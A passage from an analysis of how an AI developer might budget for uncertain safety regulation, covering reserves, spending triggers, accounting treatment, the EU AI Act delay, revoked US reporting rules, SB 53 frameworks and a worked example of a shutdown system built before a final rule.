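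A $10 million reserve would therefore cover no more scenarios than a $4 million reserve. Either would be enough 50% of the time, while $14 million would be enough 85% of the time. The average shortfall would be $4.4 million with a $10 million reserve and $2.4 million with a $14 million reserve.

Whether the extra $4 million is worth holding depends on what idle money costs. Suppose each dollar held back costs the developer 8 cents in lost returns, and each dollar raised in a hurry costs an extra 25 cents because the company has to borrow or interrupt other work. The dollars between $10 million and $14 million have a 50% chance of being useful, so holding each one saves 12.5 cents on average, more than the 8 cents it costs. The dollars between $14 million and $30 million have only a 15% chance, so holding each one saves less than 4 cents. On these figures, the developer should hold $14 million.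 It should hold the full $30 million only if emergency money cost more than about 53 cents extra per dollar.

The $14 million is also fairly stable. If the House committee approves a shutdown bill by the end of April, the revised probabilities from the earlier example raise the expected cost to $13.1 million. Without a vote, the expected cost falls to $8.2 million. The chance that $14 million is enough would be 84% after a vote and 86% without one, so the developer would not have to reopen its budget either way.

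These calculations use central cost estimates. If the new reporting and audit work cost $7.6 million, the high estimate, the third scenario would cost $17.6 million and leave a gap of $3.6 million. A credit line arranged in advance could cover that gap more cheaply than a larger reserve. The board should also decide now what it would cut or postpone if Congress required approval before release, since the plan leaves that scenario $16 million short by design.

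### Writing the triggers

A trigger needs a date, an amount, an event that outsiders can verify and one person with authority to spend the money. Without these, a committee that votes has to meet again to decide what the vote means. The sample triggers below allocate all $14 million.

| Event | Latest date | Owner | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A House committee approves a shutdown duty, with votes from both parties | 30 April 2027 | Head of infrastructure | $1.0M | Prototypes of switches for separate abilities |
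| The Senate passes a bill with compulsory outside audits | 31 October 2027 | Head of compliance | $0.5M | A trial audit, and a fee to reserve an auditor's time |
| The Senate passes a bill with a shutdown duty | 31 October 2027 | Head of infrastructure | $1.5M | Parts that the bill itself names |
| Compulsory audits become law | 5 June 2028 | Head of compliance | $3.5M, from the reserve | The remaining audit and reporting work |
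| A shutdown duty becomes law | 5 June 2028 | Head of infrastructure | $4.0M, from the reserve | Parts that do not depend on the agency's rule |
| The agency issues its shutdown rule | 5 June 2028 | Head of infrastructure | $3.5M, from the reserve | Everything else |

The triggers are tied to duties rather than bills because a bill reintroduced in the new Congress will have a new number. A trigger tied to "H.R. 9917" could not take effect after 3 January, even if Congress passed the same text.

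The committee vote releases only $1 million, since committees often approve bills that later fail. The larger early payments depend on the Senate, where most bills will still need Republican votes. But if the House had already passed the same text, the president could sign it within days of the Senate vote, and the early payments would have gained the developer very little time.

Someone other than the person who spends the money should decide whether the event has happened, because a head of infrastructure who wants more engineers might count a friendly hearing as approval. The policy team can confirm the event in writing, and the owner should then have the money within five working days without further approval. If the date passes without the event, the policy team should revise its forecast and the money should return to the reserve until the board sets a new date.

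Events inside the company can matter as much as votes. On 1 October the finance chief could check whether the model's 2027 sales are likely to reach the AI Kill Switch Act's $500 million threshold. If they are, the lawyers should treat the company as covered from January. A developer that is unsure whether it will reach the threshold might delay its $4 million payment until the check is complete, unless the law's deadline is too close.

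### Contracts that are cheap to leave

Triggers control only money that the developer is not yet obliged to spend. A right to cancel a contract increases that amount, and the developer can estimate what the right is worth. In the earlier audit example, the developer would still owe $2.4 million if a new rule disqualified the audit firm after the first year. If the chance of that is 20%, the right to cancel is worth about $480,000, so the developer should be willing to pay a somewhat higher fee for it. The clause should name the events that allow cancellation, such as a regulator's refusal to accept the firm or a final rule with different independence requirements.

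The developer can also reserve auditors' time without committing to an audit. Suppose an audit firm charges a $100,000 fee to reserve 100 days at today's rate of $5,000 a day. If a new law doubled daily rates, those days would cost $500,000 less than the market price. The fee is worth paying if the chance that rates double and the developer needs the days is above 20%.

Other terms can prevent arguments after a law passes:

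- a price per round of tests, so that a wider definition of a modified model does not reopen the whole contract
- ownership of the test materials and records, so that a replacement auditor can use them
- a change-of-law clause that settles who pays if a cloud partner has to give the developer direct control over the model
- a right to move reserved computing from testing to other work

The drawback of easy cancellation is that managers cut the contracts they can leave. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion over seven to ten years under cloud computing agreements, most of which it cannot cancel. In a bad quarter, a company with commitments like these can save money quickly only on its flexible contracts, which may include safety contracts. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring the board's safety committee, or another body outside the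 product budget, to approve any cancellation not caused by a change in the law.

### What the accounts will show

The reserve is a plan for the company's own money and does not appear in its accounts as a debt. In accounting, a "provision" is a liability whose amount or timing is uncertain, and recording one reduces profit immediately. Accounting rules generally prevent a developer from charging the cost of a future safety law against this year's profit.

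Most countries outside the United States use international accounting standards for listed companies. The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* requires a present obligation resulting from a past event before a company can record a provision. While the details of a proposed law are unsettled, an obligation arises only when the law is virtually certain to pass as drafted. A shutdown bill with a 50% chance of passing falls far short of that threshold. Even if some law were nearly certain to pass, that would not be enough while legislators were still rewriting the duty it would impose.

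A company normally cannot make a provision for future compliance spending, even after a law has passed. The best-known illustration in IAS 37 concerns a factory owner who must fit smoke filters by 30 June but has not done so. Disclosure Hub's *Improvements to IAS 37* (2024) notes that, under the standard, there is no obligating event at the previous 31 December. The owner could still avoid the cost by changing how the factory operates or by closing it.

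By the following December the deadline has passed, and the owner has been running the factory unlawfully. The owner still makes no provision for the filters but may need one for fines. A redrafted version of the example in IASB's *Present obligation recognition criterion* (2023) has the same result, with a provision for the best estimate of any fines that are more likely than not.

The same reasoning applies to a shutdown system. If a binding rule took effect on 29 September 2027 and the developer had built nothing by 31 December, the developer would make no provision for the $10 million second stage. But it might have to make a provision for fines if a regulator would probably impose them for the three months it had operated without the required controls.

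The result is different when a company has already done the damage. In the standard's example, reproduced by Better Regulation, an oil company has contaminated land in a country with no clean-up law. Once a law requiring the clean-up of that land is virtually certain, the company must provide for the cost, because the contamination has already happened. A law making developers pay for harm their models had already caused could work the same way. Changes to IAS 37 are under discussion, but the draft keeps the existing rule on proposed laws, according to a December 2025 IFRS Foundation staff paper.

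Under IAS 37, a company's published policies or sufficiently specific statements can also create an obligation if they lead other people to expect the company to meet it. If a company promises in its safety framework to compensate customers after a shutdown, it might have such an obligation once a shutdown has happened. A promise to hire an auditor next year probably would not create one, because the auditor has not yet done any work.

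US rules use a different test but usually lead to the same answer for future compliance. Under ASC 450, the standard on loss contingencies, a company records a loss when the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. The cost of operating lawfully next year is not a loss that has already occurred, so the developer records that cost when it does the work.

US and international accounting rules can differ over fines. In US accounting, "probable" means likely, which accountants usually treat as a higher bar than the international test of "more likely than not". If a fine is likely to fall between $2 million and $10 million, and no figure in that range is a better estimate than another, a company using US rules would record the minimum, $2 million, while a company using IAS 37 would record the midpoint, $6 million.

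Investors may still learn about future costs from a company's description of its risks. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that regulation of the kind the company supports could "increase our compliance burdens", but disclosing that risk does not set aside money for it. Similarly, only the board's decision to hold the invented developer's $14 million protects it, so the board should formally record that decision and who can change it.

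### Smaller developers and companies that only use models

A small developer below every legal threshold can skip most of the compliance work. Its committed budget might cover basic tests, an incident log and a simple way to stop its model. A large reserve makes little sense. If a company with $30 million in revenue has a 5% chance of needing a $4 million audit programme, the expected cost is $200,000, but setting aside the full amount would tie up more than an eighth of its revenue. It would do better to pay a small fee to reserve an auditor's time.

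The most important trigger for such a company is its own decision to train a larger model. Beginning a training run of more than 10^26 operations would bring it under California's SB 53 whatever Congress did. Its managers should include the cost of incident reporting and the law's other duties in the budget for the training run.

The Gordon-Loeb ceiling can be badly misleading for a small company, because the owners can lose no more than the business is worth. If a company worth $40 million has a 2% yearly chance of an accident that costs other people $500 million, its own expected loss is at most $800,000 a year and its ceiling about $300,000. The danger to outsiders does not depend on the company's value, so a small developer with a dangerous model should base its budget on total harm, or leave the model unreleased until it can afford to.

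A company that only uses other firms' models should commit money to listing the tasks that depend on each model and to regularly testing a fallback. It might authorise an operations manager to switch to the fallback on the day a vendor gives notice of suspension.

The company's reserve depends on how long an interruption could last. If replacing the model with temporary staff cost $20,000 a day, a 19-day interruption like June's would cost $380,000. A tested alternative from another vendor might reduce the cost to $2,000 a day, or $38,000 in total. At a 10% chance of such an interruption by June 2028, the alternative would save about $34,000 on average, so it would be worth paying up to that amount to keep it ready. The company could then hold a reserve of $38,000 instead of $380,000, provided the same order did not also take the other vendor's model offline.

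## When the final rule differs from what was built

Early work can lose value even if a law passes, because the final rule may come late, cover different systems or cost far more than expected. The hypothetical developer's plan to build its shutdown system in stages depends on how much of the first $3 million pays for reusable work, meaning work that is still useful under the final rule. Spending that the rule makes useless is called a stranded cost.

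The first stage is supposed to cut the later bill from $20 million to $10 million if a rule comes. Suppose each tenth of the first stage that proves useless adds $1 million back to that bill. At a 50% chance of a rule, building in stages is cheaper than waiting if more than 60% of the first stage is reusable. If the developer also counts the $2 million of harm prevented, that threshold falls to 20%.

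### Europe's postponed deadline

The EU's AI Act originally gave companies until 2 August 2026 to meet its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, got an extra year, until 2 August 2028. The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which matter more to a frontier developer.

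The proposal to delay the EU AI Act compliance deadline dates from 19 November 2025 (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (TechTarget, *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here*, 2026). For the eight months in between, companies had to prepare for a date that might change. In February, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to pass the delay separately and quickly, warning of a "compliance cliff" (*AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification*, 2026).

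Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay, along with late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Act describes broad outcomes, and the standards were meant to turn them into "a very clear list of how to comply", as Andreas Splittgerber, a partner at Reed Smith, put it to TechTarget. To speed up the work, the two European standards bodies would let a standard skip its final vote if the consultation went well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the first standard became applicable, ten weeks after the original deadline. That standard covers quality management and is only one of a planned suite (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in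 the Spotlight*, 2026).

The evidence on what prepared companies lost is mostly anecdotal. Bertuzzi (2026), in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, reported in January that the proposal alone was slowing compliance investment, although experts thought early movers would still have an advantage. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a member of the committee drafting the standards describes compliance teams shelving their plans and clients asking whether to cancel training. The writer, who knows the drafts well, expects the standards to confirm that companies preparing now are on the right track, but also advises companies on compliance and so has a commercial interest in their continuing to prepare.

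The amending regulation is better evidence of which work kept its value. The last column is an inference from its text.

| Work done for the old deadline | What changed | What the work is worth now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment for hiring software | The deadline moved by 16 months | Reusable after an update |
| Files treating a product's user-assistance or performance-tuning AI as a "safety component" | The definition now excludes AI intended solely for such functions | Probably stranded |
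| Plan for monitoring a system after sale | The Commission can no longer impose a template, and will publish a voluntary one by 2 September 2027 | Reusable |
| AI training for staff | Companies must support staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it | Reusable, though the law requires less |
| Files for AI in machinery | The duties move into machinery law by 2 August 2028 | Partly reusable, since manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime |

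A company usually loses less when a rule is postponed than when its definitions change. Suppose a company had spent $2 million preparing its hiring software. At 8% a year, tying up that money for another 16 months costs about $213,000. Keeping one specialist on the files for those months, at $400,000 a year, costs another $533,000, but the company could set the files aside and bring the specialist back for only the last six months, at a cost of $200,000. A new definition that excluded the software could waste most of the $2 million.

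The delay also rewarded companies that had not prepared. A high-risk system that reaches the EU market before the new date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says hiring software launched before December 2027 could stay outside the law indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, sees an incentive to launch the riskiest systems first because they carry the most duties. The exemption may not last long for software that developers keep redesigning, but a company that complied early has still paid for work a competitor may avoid.

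In late October 2025, more than nine months before the deadline, the standards bodies had still not opened the consultation on the quality management standard, which was a warning sign. A developer facing a similar gap should continue with work that any version of the standard would need, such as recording test results, and postpone work on the required format. It can hold the next payment until the consultation opens.

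A missing standard does not guarantee another delay. The Commission wanted the duties to start six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Council and Parliament both rejected that mechanism in favour of fixed dates. The duties could therefore start in December 2027 with some standards still missing.

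### A reporting duty that ended with a presidency

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers of AI systems that posed serious risks to give the government their safety test results before release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Reuters, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, 2025).

The detailed reporting rule never became final. The Commerce Department proposed it for comment on 11 September 2024 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes quarterly reports on models above 10^26 operations and on computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, including plans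 for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent follow-up questions. Tam confirms that the rule was still not final when the order ended, 131 days after the proposal.

A developer that had built a reporting system for this rule would no longer need the quarterly federal form, or the inventory of computing clusters unless it wanted that for its own planning. Its tool for counting training operations would still be useful because, as CSIS notes, most state bills still take their threshold from the order.

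The test results also remained useful after the legal duty ended, because several of the largest developers were again preparing material for federal evaluators. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had.

The warning sign was that the duty came from an executive order, which a new president can revoke on the first day, whereas repealing a statute takes both chambers of Congress. The rule's timetable also ran across a presidential election, and the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order. A developer should schedule a review of each duty based on an executive order for just after the next inauguration, and avoid contracts that serve only that duty and run past the review date.

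The current order on early government access, issued in June 2026, is as easy to revoke as Biden's was, and a later president could replace it with something stricter.

### When the rule costs more than expected

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 required public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and pay an outside auditor to check the assessment. That requirement largely survived, so early preparation was seldom wasted, but companies budgeted much too little for compliance.

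In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that the company's own assessment would cost about $91,000 per company each year, excluding the auditor's fee. A March 2005 survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, put the average first-year cost at $4.36 million. The figures are not directly comparable because the surveyed companies were large, with average revenue of about $5 billion, and their figure included the auditor's fee. But companies also underestimated their own costs. Their average estimate had risen 39% in eight months, from $3.14 million in the association's July 2004 survey.

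This was partly because the auditors' instructions came late. The SEC approved the auditing standard in June 2004, for financial years ending from mid-November that year. Auditors tested far more controls than many companies had expected. In 2007 regulators replaced the standard with one that focused audits on the largest risks, and a later SEC study found that the average cost had fallen from $2.87 million to $2.33 million.

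A frontier safety audit has the same weakness, since a bill can require the audit long before anyone defines the evidence an auditor must collect. If federal reporting and audits cost 39% more than the invented developer's $4 million estimate, the total would be about $5.6 million, still within its budgeted range of $1.9 million to $7.6 million. A trial audit of a few promises in the safety framework would show how much evidence the auditor wants for each. The developer should avoid signing a long contract based on the first year's price, because regulators may simplify the audit after companies complain.

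### Promises that become enforceable

A company can also create a costly duty for itself, because SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework enforceable.

Suppose the hypothetical developer commits in its framework to having outside evaluators test every release. It releases one new model and six updates a year, and evaluators need 60 days to test each one. Its budget covers 300 days, enough for five of the seven releases. Testing the other two would cost another $600,000, and skipping them could bring fines of up to $2 million if California treated each missed test as a violation.

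The developer will be tempted to replace the promise with something vague, such as "outside testing where appropriate". SB 53 allows this if the company publishes and explains the change. Fines for broken promises can therefore lead companies to weaken their public promises, and a company that promised little from the start faces less risk than a more ambitious one. A shared minimum standard would reduce this problem, but SB 53 mostly leaves the content of the framework to the developer.

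In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary and ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's earlier promise to unilaterally hold back more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. The new version distinguishes what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports.

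Anthropic attributed the change mainly to slow government action and to competitors that were not making the same promise. That explanation doesn't justify blaming SB 53. But anyone who had relied on the old promise learned that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment just when keeping it becomes expensive. SB 53's ban on misleading statements still applies even when a company calls its policy voluntary.

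A promise containing "every", "always" or "before any release" is a warning sign if it has no matching budget line. A developer can narrow such a promise and still let outsiders check whether it was kept. For example, it could promise outside tests for every new model, and for any update that raises a score on a named dangerous-capability test by more than a stated amount. If two of the six updates met that condition, the three rounds of testing would take 180 days and cost $900,000.

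### Building to the wording and missing the danger

A developer can comply fully with a rule and still be unprepared for a likely accident. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that regulation can produce a "lowest common denominator regulatory standard that everyone just tries to meet". He fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the government requires when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

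The final rule is more likely to differ from what a company prepared for because legislators often write definitions with the latest event in mind. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act specifically covered distilled models, which developers train on the output of a larger model, if the computing cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators probably added this because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. The rule might not have covered a small but dangerous model made by another method. The final text does not mention distillation, so a company that had organised its testing around distilled models would have had to start again, while one that tested any small model with dangerous abilities would have lost no work.

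Thierer's argument depends on companies doing more safety work when the law doesn't regulate them. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A project that tracks promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. Both assessments cover a period when most of this work was still voluntary in the United States.

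The index counted what companies reported, so some may have tested without publishing the results. Even so, four of the seven had room to improve under a minimum rule. The rule would make safety worse overall only if the three leaders cut back by more than the others improved. Thierer offers no evidence that they would, though a finance department under pressure might well ask why the company is paying for tests that no law requires.

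His warning is therefore more useful to a safety manager than to a legislator deciding whether to have a rule. If a project's staff can name the clause behind each control but not the accident it would prevent, they have probably started working to satisfy the bill's wording instead of to prevent accidents. To check for this, engineers can take a real incident, such as the Hugging Face breach, and work through what their system would have done at each step. Controls that would have helped should stay in the budget even if the bill excludes such incidents.

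### Helping to write the rule

Developers can reduce the mismatch between what they build and the final rule by influencing the rule before it is adopted. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. It calls this "coevolution" because many of the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on the state bills, the EU Code of Practice and the international commitments. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and then led work on the EU Code.

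For a mid-sized developer, this makes the leading laboratories' published frameworks a useful guide to what a law may require, though less useful for duties those laboratories oppose, such as the outside audits that Illinois made compulsory.

Anthropic has tried to shape the rules more directly. In 2025 it published a transparency framework written for legislators, and in 2026 it circulated a more demanding draft bill, AEGIS. CSIS counts the 2025 framework among the lightest of the nine texts it compared and finds it surprising that the framework has no security measures to protect model weights.

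Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry or company bends regulation to its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups.

A company can gain from rules that look costly. A $4 million reporting and audit programme would cost the invented developer about 0.7% of its $600 million revenue, but it would cost a rival with $50 million in revenue 8%. If the developer had already done most of the work, its extra cost would be even smaller. A bill written by a company can therefore hurt that company's competitors even when every duty in it is sensible.

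Safety advocates have nearly the opposite complaint, that companies will write rules too weak to constrain them. Bullock's view that AEGIS is weaker than the FRONTIER Act fits this complaint. Bengio's objection to companies that "grade their own homework" also applies to a company that writes the rules it will be judged by. This complaint and the opposite one could both be right about the same bill, since a rule can be expensive for a small rival and still require little of the company that proposed it.

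Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks's accusation by saying that start-ups are among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements. This is a fairly good answer about small start-ups, but it is weaker for rivals just above the threshold and does not address whether the duties are strict enough. The best test is probably whether a company supports specific duties that would cost it money or delay its own products.

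A developer without Anthropic's influence can still send useful evidence during a consultation. If its drills show that stopping its own machines takes 20 minutes and stopping a cloud partner's takes three hours, those times could help an agency choose a realistic limit. Spending two months of one employee's time on the comment would cost about $67,000. If the comment had a 10% chance of preventing $1 million of rework, it would be worth $100,000 to the company.

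The developer should concentrate its comments on definitions, formats and dates, and publish them. Asking for a weaker duty might save more money, but the public would bear the risk. The staff who write the comments should not be the only ones forecasting the result, because people who have argued for a clause tend to overestimate its chances of being adopted.

### What to do when the text is final

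On the day an agency publishes its rule, the lawyers should start with the definitions and transition terms. A changed definition can remove a duty, as it did for some European product software, and an exemption for existing systems can change the deadline. The lawyers should then rewrite each remaining duty as one sentence that names who must do what and by when.

Engineers can then compare those sentences with what was built and mark each part "keep", "adapt" or "drop", without dropping anything still justified by a contract or the need to prevent harm.

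The developer and the final rule in the example below are both invented. The example assumes that the developer has finished its first stage and spent the $1 million that a committee vote released for prototypes. It leaves out the $600,000 for on-call staff and drills, which has already bought a year of protection.

| Final rule | What exists | Cost | Decision | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every copy within 15 minutes | A stop control that takes up to an hour | $0.80M | Adapt: automate the slowest steps | $0.20M |
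| Suspend any account or user | Account, key and session controls | $0.60M | Keep | – |
| No duty to provide a fallback | Fallback to an earlier version | $0.50M | Keep, because customers need it | – |
| List every copy, including partners' | Record of where copies run | $0.20M | Keep | – |
| Preserve weights and logs for three years | Secure storage | $0.20M | Keep, and extend the storage period | – |
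| Report shutdowns in the agency's format | Time-stamped record | $0.10M | Adapt: rebuild the export | $0.05M |
| Separate switches for hacking and biology only | Prototypes for five abilities | $1.00M | Keep two, drop three | $0.60M |
| *Total* | | *$3.40M* | | *$0.85M* |

The developer loses a quarter of its work overall, including about 10% of the $2.4 million it spent on first-stage parts and 60% of what it spent on prototypes. The higher loss on prototypes, which the overall average doesn't show, means the developer should be more cautious next time about building anything that depends on how a regulator divides up a model's abilities.

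The calculation should count only work that the rule made useless. If the stop control failed because of poor engineering, the repair should be recorded separately, or managers will blame the legislature for their own mistakes. Someone outside the project should check the figures, since a team that argued for building early will want the reusable share to look high.

The developer should schedule the remaining work by legal deadline, starting with whatever could bring daily fines. In this example, the 15-minute limit comes before the reporting format. They should also ask the agency in writing about unclear clauses and keep the answers, because an inspector may read a clause differently a year later.

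The developer should archive dropped work with a note on why it was built and what would make it useful again, because an abandoned duty can return, as the shutdown duty did. Storing three unused prototypes costs almost nothing compared with the $600,000 spent building them, although engineers would have to retest them before using them with a newer model.
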